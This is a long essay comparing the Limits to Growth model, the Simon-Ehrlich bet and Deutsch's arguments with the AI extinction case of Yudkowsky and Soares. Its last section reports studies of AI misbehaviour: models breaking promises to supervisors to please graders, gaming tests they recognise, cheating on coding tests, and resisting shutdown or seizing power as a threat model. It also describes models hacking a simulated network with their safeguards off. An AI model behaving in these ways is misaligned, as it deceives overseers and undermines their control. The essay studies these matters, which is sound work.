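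The Limits to Growth warned that actual availability would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either index. But it also called the figure for growing use a "probable lifetime" and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the current rate of growth, so its wording was partly to blame for the misreading. Its discussion of minerals also opens by quoting a dated warning that silver, tin and uranium might be "in short supply even at higher prices" by the turn of the century.

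The table's more generous column was also a poor guide to future supply. With five times the known reserves, gold would have lasted until 2001, copper until 2020 and petroleum until 2022, but all three are still available. Known reserves include only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so rising prices add to them.

Some later critics of *The Limits to Growth* chose the wrong mineral as an example. Landau-Taylor, in *Palladium*, includes the book among failed predictions of doom because it argued that the world would exhaust "aluminum and chromium". Even in the book's most pessimistic calculation, chromium lasts until about 2065.

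### Nordhaus and the Sussex group

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, was one of the harshest early critics. Oltmans (1974) recorded his main objections in *On Growth*, a book of interviews. The modellers assumed that people have more children as they get richer, although almost every study had found the opposite. They left out inventions, although output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. They also left out prices, so when a resource ran low in the model, nobody economised, recycled or switched to something else. Nordhaus added that the model might as well describe an ant colony, and that the modellers had not checked their equations against data.

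Nordhaus was speaking mainly about Forrester's *World Dynamics*, the only one of the two models then generally available, and his objections fit World3 less well. In World3, families want fewer children as industrial output per person rises, after a delay of a generation or two. The team later said it had also included some technologies from the start, such as better farming and the replacement of scarce resources. Nordhaus's criticism of the evidence was stronger. Hayes, who was fairly sympathetic to the book's message, found no statistical analysis of how errors in the 400 constants would affect the results.

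Two decades later, the team published an update called *Beyond the Limits*. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, responded with a model simple enough to solve by hand. In it, labour receives 60 percent of income, capital 20 percent, land 10 percent and natural resources 10 percent. Population grows by 1 percent a year, the amount of land is fixed, and the use of resources shrinks by 0.5 percent a year as they run out. Each worker therefore has less and less land and material to work with. The technical progress needed to make up for this is

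(0.2 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.005) = 0.0025

or a quarter of 1 percent a year. The first term is the combined share of land and resources times population growth, and the second is the share of resources times the rate at which their use shrinks. In rich countries, technical progress had been 1 to 2 percent a year. With none at all, living standards in the model fall indefinitely; with anything above a quarter of 1 percent, they rise indefinitely.

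That result also depends on Nordhaus's assumption that other inputs can always make up for a scarce one, however little of it is left. He acknowledged that the economy would decline if it needed some minimum amount of a resource for every unit of output and technology did not reduce that amount. Prices would not help in that case, because they "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". He concluded that both sides had argued too much from theory and that only evidence about the real economy could settle the question.

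Nordhaus was less confident about pollution. It is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so polluters do not pay more as the damage grows unless governments make them. He wrote that earlier false cries of wolf did not mean "that the woods are safe", and he thought it reckless to dismiss environmental worries without examining them.

Thirteen researchers at the University of Sussex published the longest rebuttal in 1973, and it soon appeared abroad as *Models of Doom*. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, a history critical of the Sussex group, quotes their main result, which was that adding continuing technical progress throughout the model had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". The Sussex group also found that World3 could not run backwards in time. Turner dismisses this objection on the grounds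 that a model does not need to run backwards to run forwards properly.

The two groups disagreed most about how technology improves. The MIT team tested most new technologies as one-time improvements. If factories cut their pollution per unit of output to a quarter, total pollution is back where it started once output has doubled twice. The Sussex group assumed that technology would keep improving every year, and if it improves as fast as output grows, pollution never rises. In their reply, Meadows and colleagues accused Sussex of treating technology as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force", according to MacNeil. They did not find it surprising that a model with exponentially improving technology allows exponential growth. Nordhaus made the opposite complaint about the MIT runs, comparing them to pulling dead rabbits out of a hat that contained only dead rabbits.

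Each side was right about the other's model. Whether World3 collapses depends largely on an assumed rate of progress, which neither side could derive from the model. Over the following decades, progress in minerals and food was much closer to what the Sussex researchers had assumed. But they did not deny that physical limits exist, and Marie Jahoda, who chaired their project, warned readers not to conclude from the MIT team's mistakes that they could "sit back and relax".

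### Comparisons with later data

Several researchers have since compared the book's scenarios with what happened. Turner (2008), at Australia's national science agency, found that data for 1970 to 2000 were close to the standard run and did not match the scenarios with comprehensive new technology or a stabilised world.

Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise with more recent data on ten quantities, including population, food, industrial output, pollution and human welfare. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) describes the four scenarios she used. The first, "business as usual", is the standard run and ends in collapse when resources run out. The second has twice the resources and ends in collapse from pollution, a rough stand-in for climate change. The third adds exceptionally fast technical progress to the second, and rising costs eventually cause a decline but no collapse. In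 the fourth, people also change their priorities, and population and welfare stabilise at a high level.

The best fits were the version of business as usual with doubled resources and the scenario with fast technical progress. Herrington had expected the original business-as-usual scenario to fit best. She concluded that growth would slow and then stop within a decade or so, but left open whether a collapse would follow. Only one of the two best-fitting scenarios ends in collapse, and the data up to then weren't enough to distinguish between them.

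In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's constants until its curves came as close as possible to the historical data, then ran the model forward. In that run, growth turned into decline between 2024 and 2030 because resources ran short, according to Resilience. Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University had also recalibrated the model. One of them, Aled Jones, said in Cambridge Network's *Innovations delay population collapse* that some of the original assumptions had been "too pessimistic", since the world had spent more on fighting pollution than the team expected. Their version, which relied on what Jones called "reasonable guesses" about the planet's limits, still showed a collapse this century.

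These studies show that World3 describes the period of growth fairly well. That is weak evidence for the collapse, because extending the trends of 1970 would also have matched several decades of growth. The collapse depends on how many resources the Earth holds and how much pollution it can absorb, and the model's users have to guess both. Tuning the constants to past data does not remove the guesswork, since many different guesses can fit the same data.

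Where the team's figures can be clearly checked, they have been too high on population and too low on food. The team projected 7 billion people by about 2002, but the world reached that number roughly eight years later, by MacNeil's count. The main scenario in *Beyond the Limits* was further off. According to Nordhaus, it shows food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40 percent over the next three decades. Actual food production per person kept rising.

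### What the book predicted

Meadows and colleagues repeatedly told readers not to treat the model runs as forecasts. They deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs and wrote that the exact timing of events was "not meaningful". They compared their aim to predicting that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without saying when or where. They also thought the model was valid only until growth ended, because people would surely change their behaviour once collapse began.

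But *The Limits to Growth* stated confidently that if nothing major changed, population and industrial growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Hayes noticed such blunt statements among the disclaimers, and in *American Scientist* he called the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

People soon forgot the disclaimers. Nordhaus told Oltmans that the modellers predicted lower living standards by 2050 and either a pollution catastrophe or universal starvation by 2070. *Newsweek* put an empty horn of plenty on its cover with the headline "Running Out of Everything". Many people now believe the book predicted a collapse by 2000, but Turner points out that it didn't. Even William Page, one of the Sussex critics, had written that the team were showing what could happen if trends continued, not trying to predict the future.

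The book's main claim was therefore a conditional warning with a deadline of about 2072, and its computer runs were scenarios. Defenders of the AI warnings who say that the old doomsayers gave dates are right about Ehrlich but wrong about The Limits to Growth, the most famous computer forecast of the period. Critics are also wrong to list the book among failed predictions. Its estimates of mineral lifetimes were poor, but the deadline for its main claim is almost half a century away.

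The condition also makes the claim hard to test. The warning applied if trends continued "unchanged", and population growth has already slowed a lot. If there is no collapse by 2072, a defender could say the world took a different path. The team's claim about technology is easier to test. They wrote that even the most optimistic technological improvements had not postponed the collapse beyond 2100 in any of their runs, so they would be wrong if the world kept growing past that date with the help of technology alone.

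The Limits to Growth did not predict extinction either. It expected a collapse to leave some people alive, though with "very little left with which to build a new society".

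## The Simon–Ehrlich bet and how scarcity forecasts failed

Nobody can settle the main claim of *The Limits to Growth* before 2072, but in 1980 Ehrlich agreed to a test that would take only ten years. The challenge came from Julian Simon, an economist and business professor who thought people would keep finding ways around shortages. Ehrlich had given even odds that England would cease to exist, and in *Social Science Quarterly* Simon offered to bet against him. Simon also offered, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials free of government control would not become more expensive "in the long run".

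In a 1974 book that Bauch quotes, Ehrlich had already written that accessible supplies of "many key minerals" would be nearly depleted before 1985. Metal prices had been rising for most of the 1970s, so he had some reason to feel confident.

### The terms and the cheque

Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and any end date more than a year away. *Scientific wagers* recounts that Ehrlich brought in two physicists, John Harte and John Holdren, and the three chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal on 29 September 1980. Ten years later, they would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the total had risen above $1,000, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it had fallen below $1,000, they would pay him.

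Emmett and Grabowski (2022) point out in *Better lucky than good* that, in financial terms, Simon was selling the metals short. A short seller profits when the price falls and loses when it rises, so Simon's possible loss had no limit. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, and only if the metals became worthless.

Tin is an example of how the bet was calculated. *Tin*, Carlin's price history from the US Geological Survey, gives the metal's average price as $8.46 a pound in 1980 and $3.86 in 1990. In 1980, $200 bought about 23.6 pounds, which was worth $91 in 1990. Consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent over the decade, so that $91 was worth only $58 in 1980 dollars, a loss of $142.

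All five metals fell in price after inflation, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. He enclosed no note, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

Most accounts say that the basket had lost $576 of its $1,000, but the prices do not support this. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) compares average prices for the two years. Tin and tungsten were more than 60 percent cheaper, copper was about 24 percent cheaper, and nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper. On $200 each, those falls add up to well under $400. The figures fit much better if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars:

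| | In 1980 dollars | In 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| What the basket cost in 1980 | $1,000 | about $1,580 |
| What the same metals were worth in 1990 | about $635 | about $1,004 |
| What Ehrlich owed | about $365 | $576 |

On this reading, the basket's real price fell by a little over a third, not by more than half. The metals would have sold for almost exactly $1,000 in 1990, and Simon won because nearly everything else had become more expensive.

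*The Limits to Growth*'s lead author, Donella Meadows, quoted Ehrlich comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually.

### How a high price creates supply

Simon's short 1996 article *Resources and Population* set out the theory behind his confidence. More people and higher incomes increase demand for a resource, which raises its price. The higher price makes it worthwhile to search for new supplies and substitutes. Most searchers fail, but some eventually succeed. Simon's boldest claim was that this leaves people better off than if the shortage had never happened. He reasoned that the discoveries outlast the shortage, so people still have the new mine or the cheaper material after the price falls.

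Tin went through most of these steps. Its price almost quintupled between 1970 and 1980, and more than doubled after inflation. Exploration became more profitable, and miners developed rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon. Brazil had been a minor producer, but by the end of the 1980s it was mining about a quarter of the world's tin. Manufacturers also had more reason to save tin or replace it, and they switched to aluminium and plastic for packaging. High prices encourage recycling too, because scrap that was not worth collecting at $2 a pound may be worth collecting at $8, and they give engineers a reason to invent processes that use less metal. With more tin for sale and fewer buyers, the price fell.

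The price of tin might have fallen sooner without the International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming countries that bought tin when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. According to Carlin, a recession in 1981 and 1982 sharply reduced demand, and the council borrowed heavily to keep buying. It reached its credit limit in late 1985. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for about three years, and the average price dropped from $5.96 a pound in 1985 to $3.83 in 1986. USGS's *Historical trends in U.S. mineral statistics for selected non-ferrous metals* (2002) attributes tin's price peak in the 1980s to the council's failed attempts at control and finds no connection between the peak and world production.

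Ehrlich had treated the price of tin as a sign of physical scarcity, even though governments were trying to manage it. Simon had wanted to bet only on materials that governments did not control, but one of his two biggest wins came from tin, whose price governments had propped up for half the decade. Still, the International Tin Council ran out of money partly because new mines and substitutes kept adding to the surplus it had to buy.

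Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of his history of the bet, describes a cycle in which scarcity raises prices, high prices bring investment, and investment brings abundance or even a glut. A forecaster who extrapolates from the scarce part of the cycle will expect disaster just as new supply is on its way. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons bet $5,000 that oil, then about $65 a barrel, would average more than $200 in 2010, but it averaged $80.

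### What the mechanism needs

Simon's theory works only under certain conditions, the first of which is that someone owns the resource. A company that owns a tin mine can leave ore in the ground and sell it later for more. If a fishing crew leaves fish in the open sea, another crew will probably catch them, so a rising price encourages everyone to fish harder and the stock shrinks faster. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point about ocean fisheries in *Truth Serum*, and notes that fish farms, where the fish do have owners, can more than make up for the decline in wild fish. Simon knew that ownership mattered, and he blamed some environmental problems on governments that had failed to secure property rights.

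Prices also have to include the costs. The price of tin roughly reflects what it takes to get another pound of it, but in the 1960s the price of leaded petrol did not include the harm that lead did to children's brains. Nobody could make money by reducing harm like that, so a shortage of clean air never showed up as a higher price. Simon liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner. Sabin replies that this was partly because people like Ehrlich had campaigned for regulations, which forced manufacturers to take lead out of petrol and paint. Many economists would tax pollution so that prices include its cost, but Sabin notes that such taxes have been very hard to pass.

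Responding to a shortage takes time. Geologists have to find a deposit, and a company has to raise money, build a mine and connect it to a port. Brazil's tin took most of a decade to transform the market. Buyers of tin could use aluminium or put off buying, but people with no food cannot wait for next year's harvest. Whether a shortage becomes a disaster therefore depends on how quickly it arrives compared with the remedy, and on whether stocks can cover the gap.

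Finally, there have to be many attempts, and the failures have to be survivable. In Simon's own account, most searchers fail. This does little harm in mining, where a company that drills in the wrong place loses its investors' money while its competitors drill elsewhere and can learn from its mistake. The theory gives no comparable reason for confidence when everyone depends on a single attempt, or when one failure would ruin the people who would have to try again.

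Metals meet these conditions unusually well. They have owners and a world market, most have partial substitutes, and a shortage usually builds over years. Food meets them less well, because the poor may be unable to pay when the price rises, as happened in Bangladesh in 1974. Ehrlich had made his name with forecasts about food, and Our World in Data calls it puzzling that he accepted a bet on metals.

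### Other decades

Simon was also lucky with his dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. They spent the same amount on each of the five metals at the start of each period and compared the basket's inflation-adjusted value at the end. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent, and 59.5 percent of the bets that ran for 25 years. The decade he and Simon chose was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

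These results are weaker evidence for scarcity than they appear. The 99 periods overlap heavily, since a bet that starts in 1950 and one that starts in 1951 share nine years. The century contains only about ten separate decades, and six wins out of ten would not be surprising if the odds were even. The average also depends a lot on the commodity boom of the 2000s. *Luck or Skill?* (2009), the team's working paper, had data only up to 2007 and found an average gain of 10.5 percent. Adding the period from 1998 to 2008, Ehrlich's best, raised the average to 12.8 percent.

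The design of the basket also favors Ehrlich. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 of each becomes $400 and $100, so the pair rises from $400 to $500, a gain of 25 percent, even though the two prices changed by the same factor in opposite directions. A basket bought in equal dollar amounts therefore tends to gain when prices swing widely, even if they have no long-run trend. This probably explains part of why Kiel and colleagues got different results from Our World in Data, which tested each metal separately for each decade since 1900 and found that the two men would have split the bets about evenly.

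The same analysis found that the real prices of the five metals are similar to those in 1900, though the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. If growing demand were using up accessible ore faster than people could find more or do without it, prices should now be far above their 1900 level. This is much better evidence against Ehrlich than his loss of the bet, because it covers more than a century and does not depend on a lucky starting date.

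But it does not fully support Simon either. He wrote that natural resources become less scarce "with every passing decade and century", and he measured scarcity by price. Flat prices mean only that supply has kept up with demand. Metals now take fewer hours of work to buy, but mainly because wages have risen. Simon also lost a short-term bet. In 1996 he wagered that the price of timber would fall over the next five years, and he paid up in 1997 when he saw that it would not.

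### The bet that Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet. They listed 15 trends and offered to bet $1,000 on each getting worse over ten years. They predicted, for example, that in 2002–2004 the world would be warmer than in 1992–1994, with more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland per person, fewer species and more deaths from AIDS.

Simon declined. He said Ehrlich and Schneider's offer was like betting on the condition of the track at the next Olympics, whereas he was willing to bet on the results. He was interested in direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, food and disease. A rise in carbon dioxide was not such a measure, because it might or might not harm people.

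Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak worked out who would have won, in a two-part 2021 paper that Caplan summarises. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, and the data could not settle the other three. With the most recent data instead of the 2004 data, Ehrlich and Schneider still won nine and Simon three. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as predicted and then fell sharply. But Simon did far better on the measures he had suggested himself. Life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994, rose by 2.6 years over the next decade and reached 72.6 by 2018. People also had more to eat, and they ate more fish if farmed fish are counted. Of his indicators, only skin cancer got worse.

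*Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* quotes the Ehrlichs' explanation of the offer. They wanted, among other things, to show the public that Simon "blusters and asserts" but backs down when seriously challenged. Caplan thinks Simon's refusal proves little, since anyone can offer terms so one-sided that no sensible opponent would accept. He is more struck by how mild the 15 predictions were, with Ehrlich no longer forecasting mass starvation when money was at stake.

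The two lists were compatible, and most items on both came true. People lived longer, while the world warmed and carbon dioxide in the air increased. The two sides disagreed about whether the environmental trends would eventually reverse the gains in welfare, which neither list could test within ten years.

### How much the wager can support

Karpf, who writes about the history of technology and politics, argues that Simon's admirers concluded far too much from a lucky win. His main example is "The Doomslayer", a 1997 *Wired* profile of Simon that listed common worries about resources, pollution and extinct species and declared them all false. In Karpf's view, the magazine had little evidence beyond the $576.07 Simon won. He also points out that Simon had claimed that human ingenuity would keep making resources more abundant, not merely that the high prices of 1980 would come down. One decade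 of metal prices could hardly establish the broader claim.

Karpf is right that a fall in the price of tungsten, one of the metals in the bet, is not evidence about smog or species loss. Kiel and colleagues also warn against using the bet's result to oppose environmental regulation. But Karpf is less fair to Simon, whose case rested on long series of data on health, food, prices and pollution. He also criticizes Ehrlich, who he says had far too much confidence in very basic models and learned nothing when they failed.

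Karpf adds a second bet from the same magazine. In 1995 the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly pressed Kirkpatrick Sale, a critic of technology, to say when society would collapse. Sale "blurted out" 2020, and they bet $1,000 on whether three things would happen by then: a currency collapse, a war between rich and poor, and environmental disasters. The judge ruled for Sale only on the environmental disasters, and Kelly won. Karpf would have preferred to ask whether the world had moved in Sale's direction or in Kelly's, which is a reasonable question but not the one they bet on, since Sale had agreed to a specific date.

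### Deutsch's stronger claim

Simon argued from trends, while the physicist David Deutsch makes a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). How society fares in the long run depends on what people will know by then, and nobody can predict the content of a future discovery without already having made it. A forecaster who says that a resource will run out has to assume that people will keep using it in the ways they know now. Deutsch concludes that such forecasts are prophecy, however careful the calculations.

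Deutsch's example is the colour television. Engineers had struggled to find a material that would glow a good red on the screen, and the one that worked contained a little of the rare element europium, as MIT OpenCourseWare explains. When colour sets became popular in the 1970s, a friend of his argued that there was too little europium for everyone to have one and that society would split into those who could afford colour and those who could not, according to Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity*. The friend had assumed that colour television would always need the same kind of screen. Flat screens have since replaced the old tubes, and colour sets are cheap almost everywhere.

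Ehrlich's famine forecast is an exception to this pattern. The high-yield wheat that did much to prevent the famines he predicted for the 1970s already existed when he wrote, and he discussed it. He went wrong mainly by underrating it. Deutsch's argument is strongest for forecasts that look several decades ahead and weak for those that cover the next few harvests.

It also undermines confident optimism. If nobody can foresee the discoveries that would make copper cheap, Simon could not have known that they would happen. Deutsch seems to accept this. In a passage reprinted in *The Principle of Optimism*, he describes optimism as a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success". He holds that no law of nature prevents progress and that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". In a passage quoted in Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, he therefore wants societies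 to choose institutions for their ability to correct mistakes and recover from disasters.

But unpredictable knowledge can create dangers as well as remove them. In 1935 nobody could have based a sound forecast on nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938. Less than seven years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A forecaster who assumed that weapons would not change would have made the same mistake as Deutsch's friend with the televisions, but in the other direction. Deutsch could answer, correctly, that people can also discover defences, but his argument gives no reason to expect the defence to come before the weapon.

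## The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

The AI extinction warning concerns a technology that might act against people without anyone telling it to, whereas the atomic bomb needed people to decide to drop it. The warning's best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. The warning is conditional, so nobody could test it if such a machine were never built.

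The argument has five premises, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and sooner or later someone will.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
3. Whatever goals a superintelligence had, it would usually achieve them better if humans could not interfere.
4. It could take control from humans, and kill everyone, if it tried.
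5. The first serious failure could be the last, so developers may get no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the AI to hate anyone. *The Problem*, MIRI's separate statement of the same case, says a superintelligence would care about humanity roughly as much as builders care about the crabgrass on a construction site.

Most researchers who share the worry are less certain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split a similar argument into six steps and gave each a rough probability. All six have to hold, so he multiplied the probabilities and got about 5 percent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon. To reach 90 percent with five premises, each would have to be about 98 percent likely on average, given the ones before it. If each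 were 80 percent likely, the chance that all five hold would be about a third.

Others accept only part of the argument. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate the claim that advanced AI would seek power from the claim that human-level AI would quickly lead to something far more capable. A reader can believe the first and doubt the second. The philosopher Will MacAskill was disappointed by the book's arguments, and *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* countered that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident that a race to superintelligence would end well. MacAskill answered that he had not disputed a 10 percent chance of ruin, which was not the book's thesis. Several critics have shown that the book is overconfident, but that does not refute these milder versions of the argument.

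### Building a superintelligence

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI can be as simple as connecting more chips. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. AlphaGo Zero learned the game from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days.

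Unlike Go, much of the world lacks fixed rules and a clear winner. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible. He thinks making large language models (the systems behind chatbots) bigger will not be nearly enough. He calls the idea that these models will program their own successors a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce even general intelligence.

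Some of this scepticism is now out of date. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, but agents now do a growing share of the research at the leading labs. One of Newport's readers pointed out that the best models scored below 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of non-verbal reasoning, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. The book describes a fictional AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as soon as it finishes training. In December 2025 Kraus called the hypothesis arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

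Brookings also noted, in a point that has held up better, that recent gains had come mostly in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where a computer can mark the answers and training can reward the right ones. The same is true of proving theorems and breaking into computers, but not of persuading a government or running a long military campaign, because nobody can repeat those a million times and score each attempt. Newport may therefore be right that something is still missing, but his confidence that it is "many, many" innovations away is hard to justify after the past year.

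### What training teaches

Training a modern AI adjusts billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell what goals result by reading the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call such systems "grown, not crafted", and compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who ate well and left them craving ice cream. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can stop, run a test and change the training.

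Reinforcement learning now provides more direct evidence than the analogy with evolution. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers want or to do what the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

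Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, then trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task and had it promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though it could complete the task by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

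| Snapshot of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 settings. On average, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed much less over training, so the later snapshots had not simply become more obedient to whatever they read. Finally, the team tested models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. In one model, the average shift towards the grader's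 preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but in another it rose only from 2 to 15.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and that the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Companies also give models safety training before releasing them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are encouraging, but they cannot rule out that the model's only goal is to please graders. A model with that goal would also do well on tests of good behaviour, and Højmark and colleagues collected examples of models recognising such a test and choosing the answer they expected it to reward.

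The study gives good support to a modest form of the second premise, that training can teach a goal that differs from the intended one. It gives less support to the book's prediction of an AI with "strange alien purposes", because pleasing the grader is a fairly predictable failure and researchers know what to look for.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell a right solution from a wrong one. Their reply may hold for a complete solution delivered at once, but it is less convincing for smaller pieces of work, such as better tests, which people can check against models whose goals they already know. Højmark and colleagues checked their own method this way.

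### Why it would resist control

The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would have similar reasons to avoid shutdown, protect their goals and gather resources. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. An AI cannot finish its task after someone switches it off, and it will stop pursuing its goal if someone replaces that goal. More computing power and money also help with most projects. MIRI adds that humans could build a rival superintelligence, which gives the first one a reason to stop them.

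Some economists' reasoning counts against the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone, because even a party that is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this reasoning fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over, just as people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book assumes its conclusion by defining intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it. An economist, for example, can understand markets without directing them. Reason also argues that language models only predict, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional software that engineers can read.

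The objection is right that understanding does not have to come with goals, but its description of the technology is out of date. Companies are now deliberately building systems that have both. Customers want systems that get things done, and developers use reinforcement learning to train the models themselves to carry out tasks, as OpenAI did with o3.

It is much less clear how far those goals reach. In *Book Review*, the reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes objected that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things at all. The reviewer later added an Anthropic report suggesting that this might be starting to happen. Models grading transcripts gave positive verdicts about 74 percent of the time when a negative verdict would get the transcript's author "punished", and only 3 percent of the time when a positive verdict would. The models seem to have had a preference,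 apparently a kind one, about the consequences.

The third premise requires the AI to have goals that extend well beyond the task at hand. An AI whose only goal was a high mark for today's program would have little use for a planet full of power stations, but one that sought high marks to protect a longer-term aim might have a great deal of use for it. Højmark and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish these two cases, and nobody else has yet shown which one training tends to produce.

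### Whether it could succeed

The clearest recent evidence about dangerous AI abilities comes from hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, designed it to have no way in, and had the security design reviewed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its last run stopped by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had beaten even AISI's easier simulation, a small and weakly defended network, until April.

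The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In separate tests on real systems, reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

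An AI that can break into a network may still be unable to kill everyone. One of Newport's readers complained that people who warn of extinction never explain how an AI without a body would cause it. Another replied that it could shut off electricity, water and telecommunications, after which shops would run out of food and most people would starve within months. That would be far worse than anything Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s, but people who grow their own food would have a good chance of surviving.

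The book's story therefore goes further. Sable starts a pandemic, improves itself, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants. MIRI suggests that the waste heat from this construction could make the planet uninhabitable within months. That would kill everyone, but it depends on machines that nobody has built and that may be very hard to build.

The difficulty depends partly on how much thinking can replace experiments. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, and so do about 200 years of thinking every week. It admits that their technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because they would still have to wait for tests. If an experiment with a germ takes two weeks, an AI can run only 26 in a row in a year, however fast it thinks. MIRI answers that such an AI would plan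 the way designers of space probes do, with careful simulation and very few trials. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a lot, but doubts that it would make self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

The magazine Reason argues that complexity would leave a superintelligence uncertain for the same reasons that human planners are. Some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. The magazine puts ecosystems, markets and societies in this group. It adds that markets and societies would respond to anything the AI did, so the AI would face many opponents who kept changing their behaviour.

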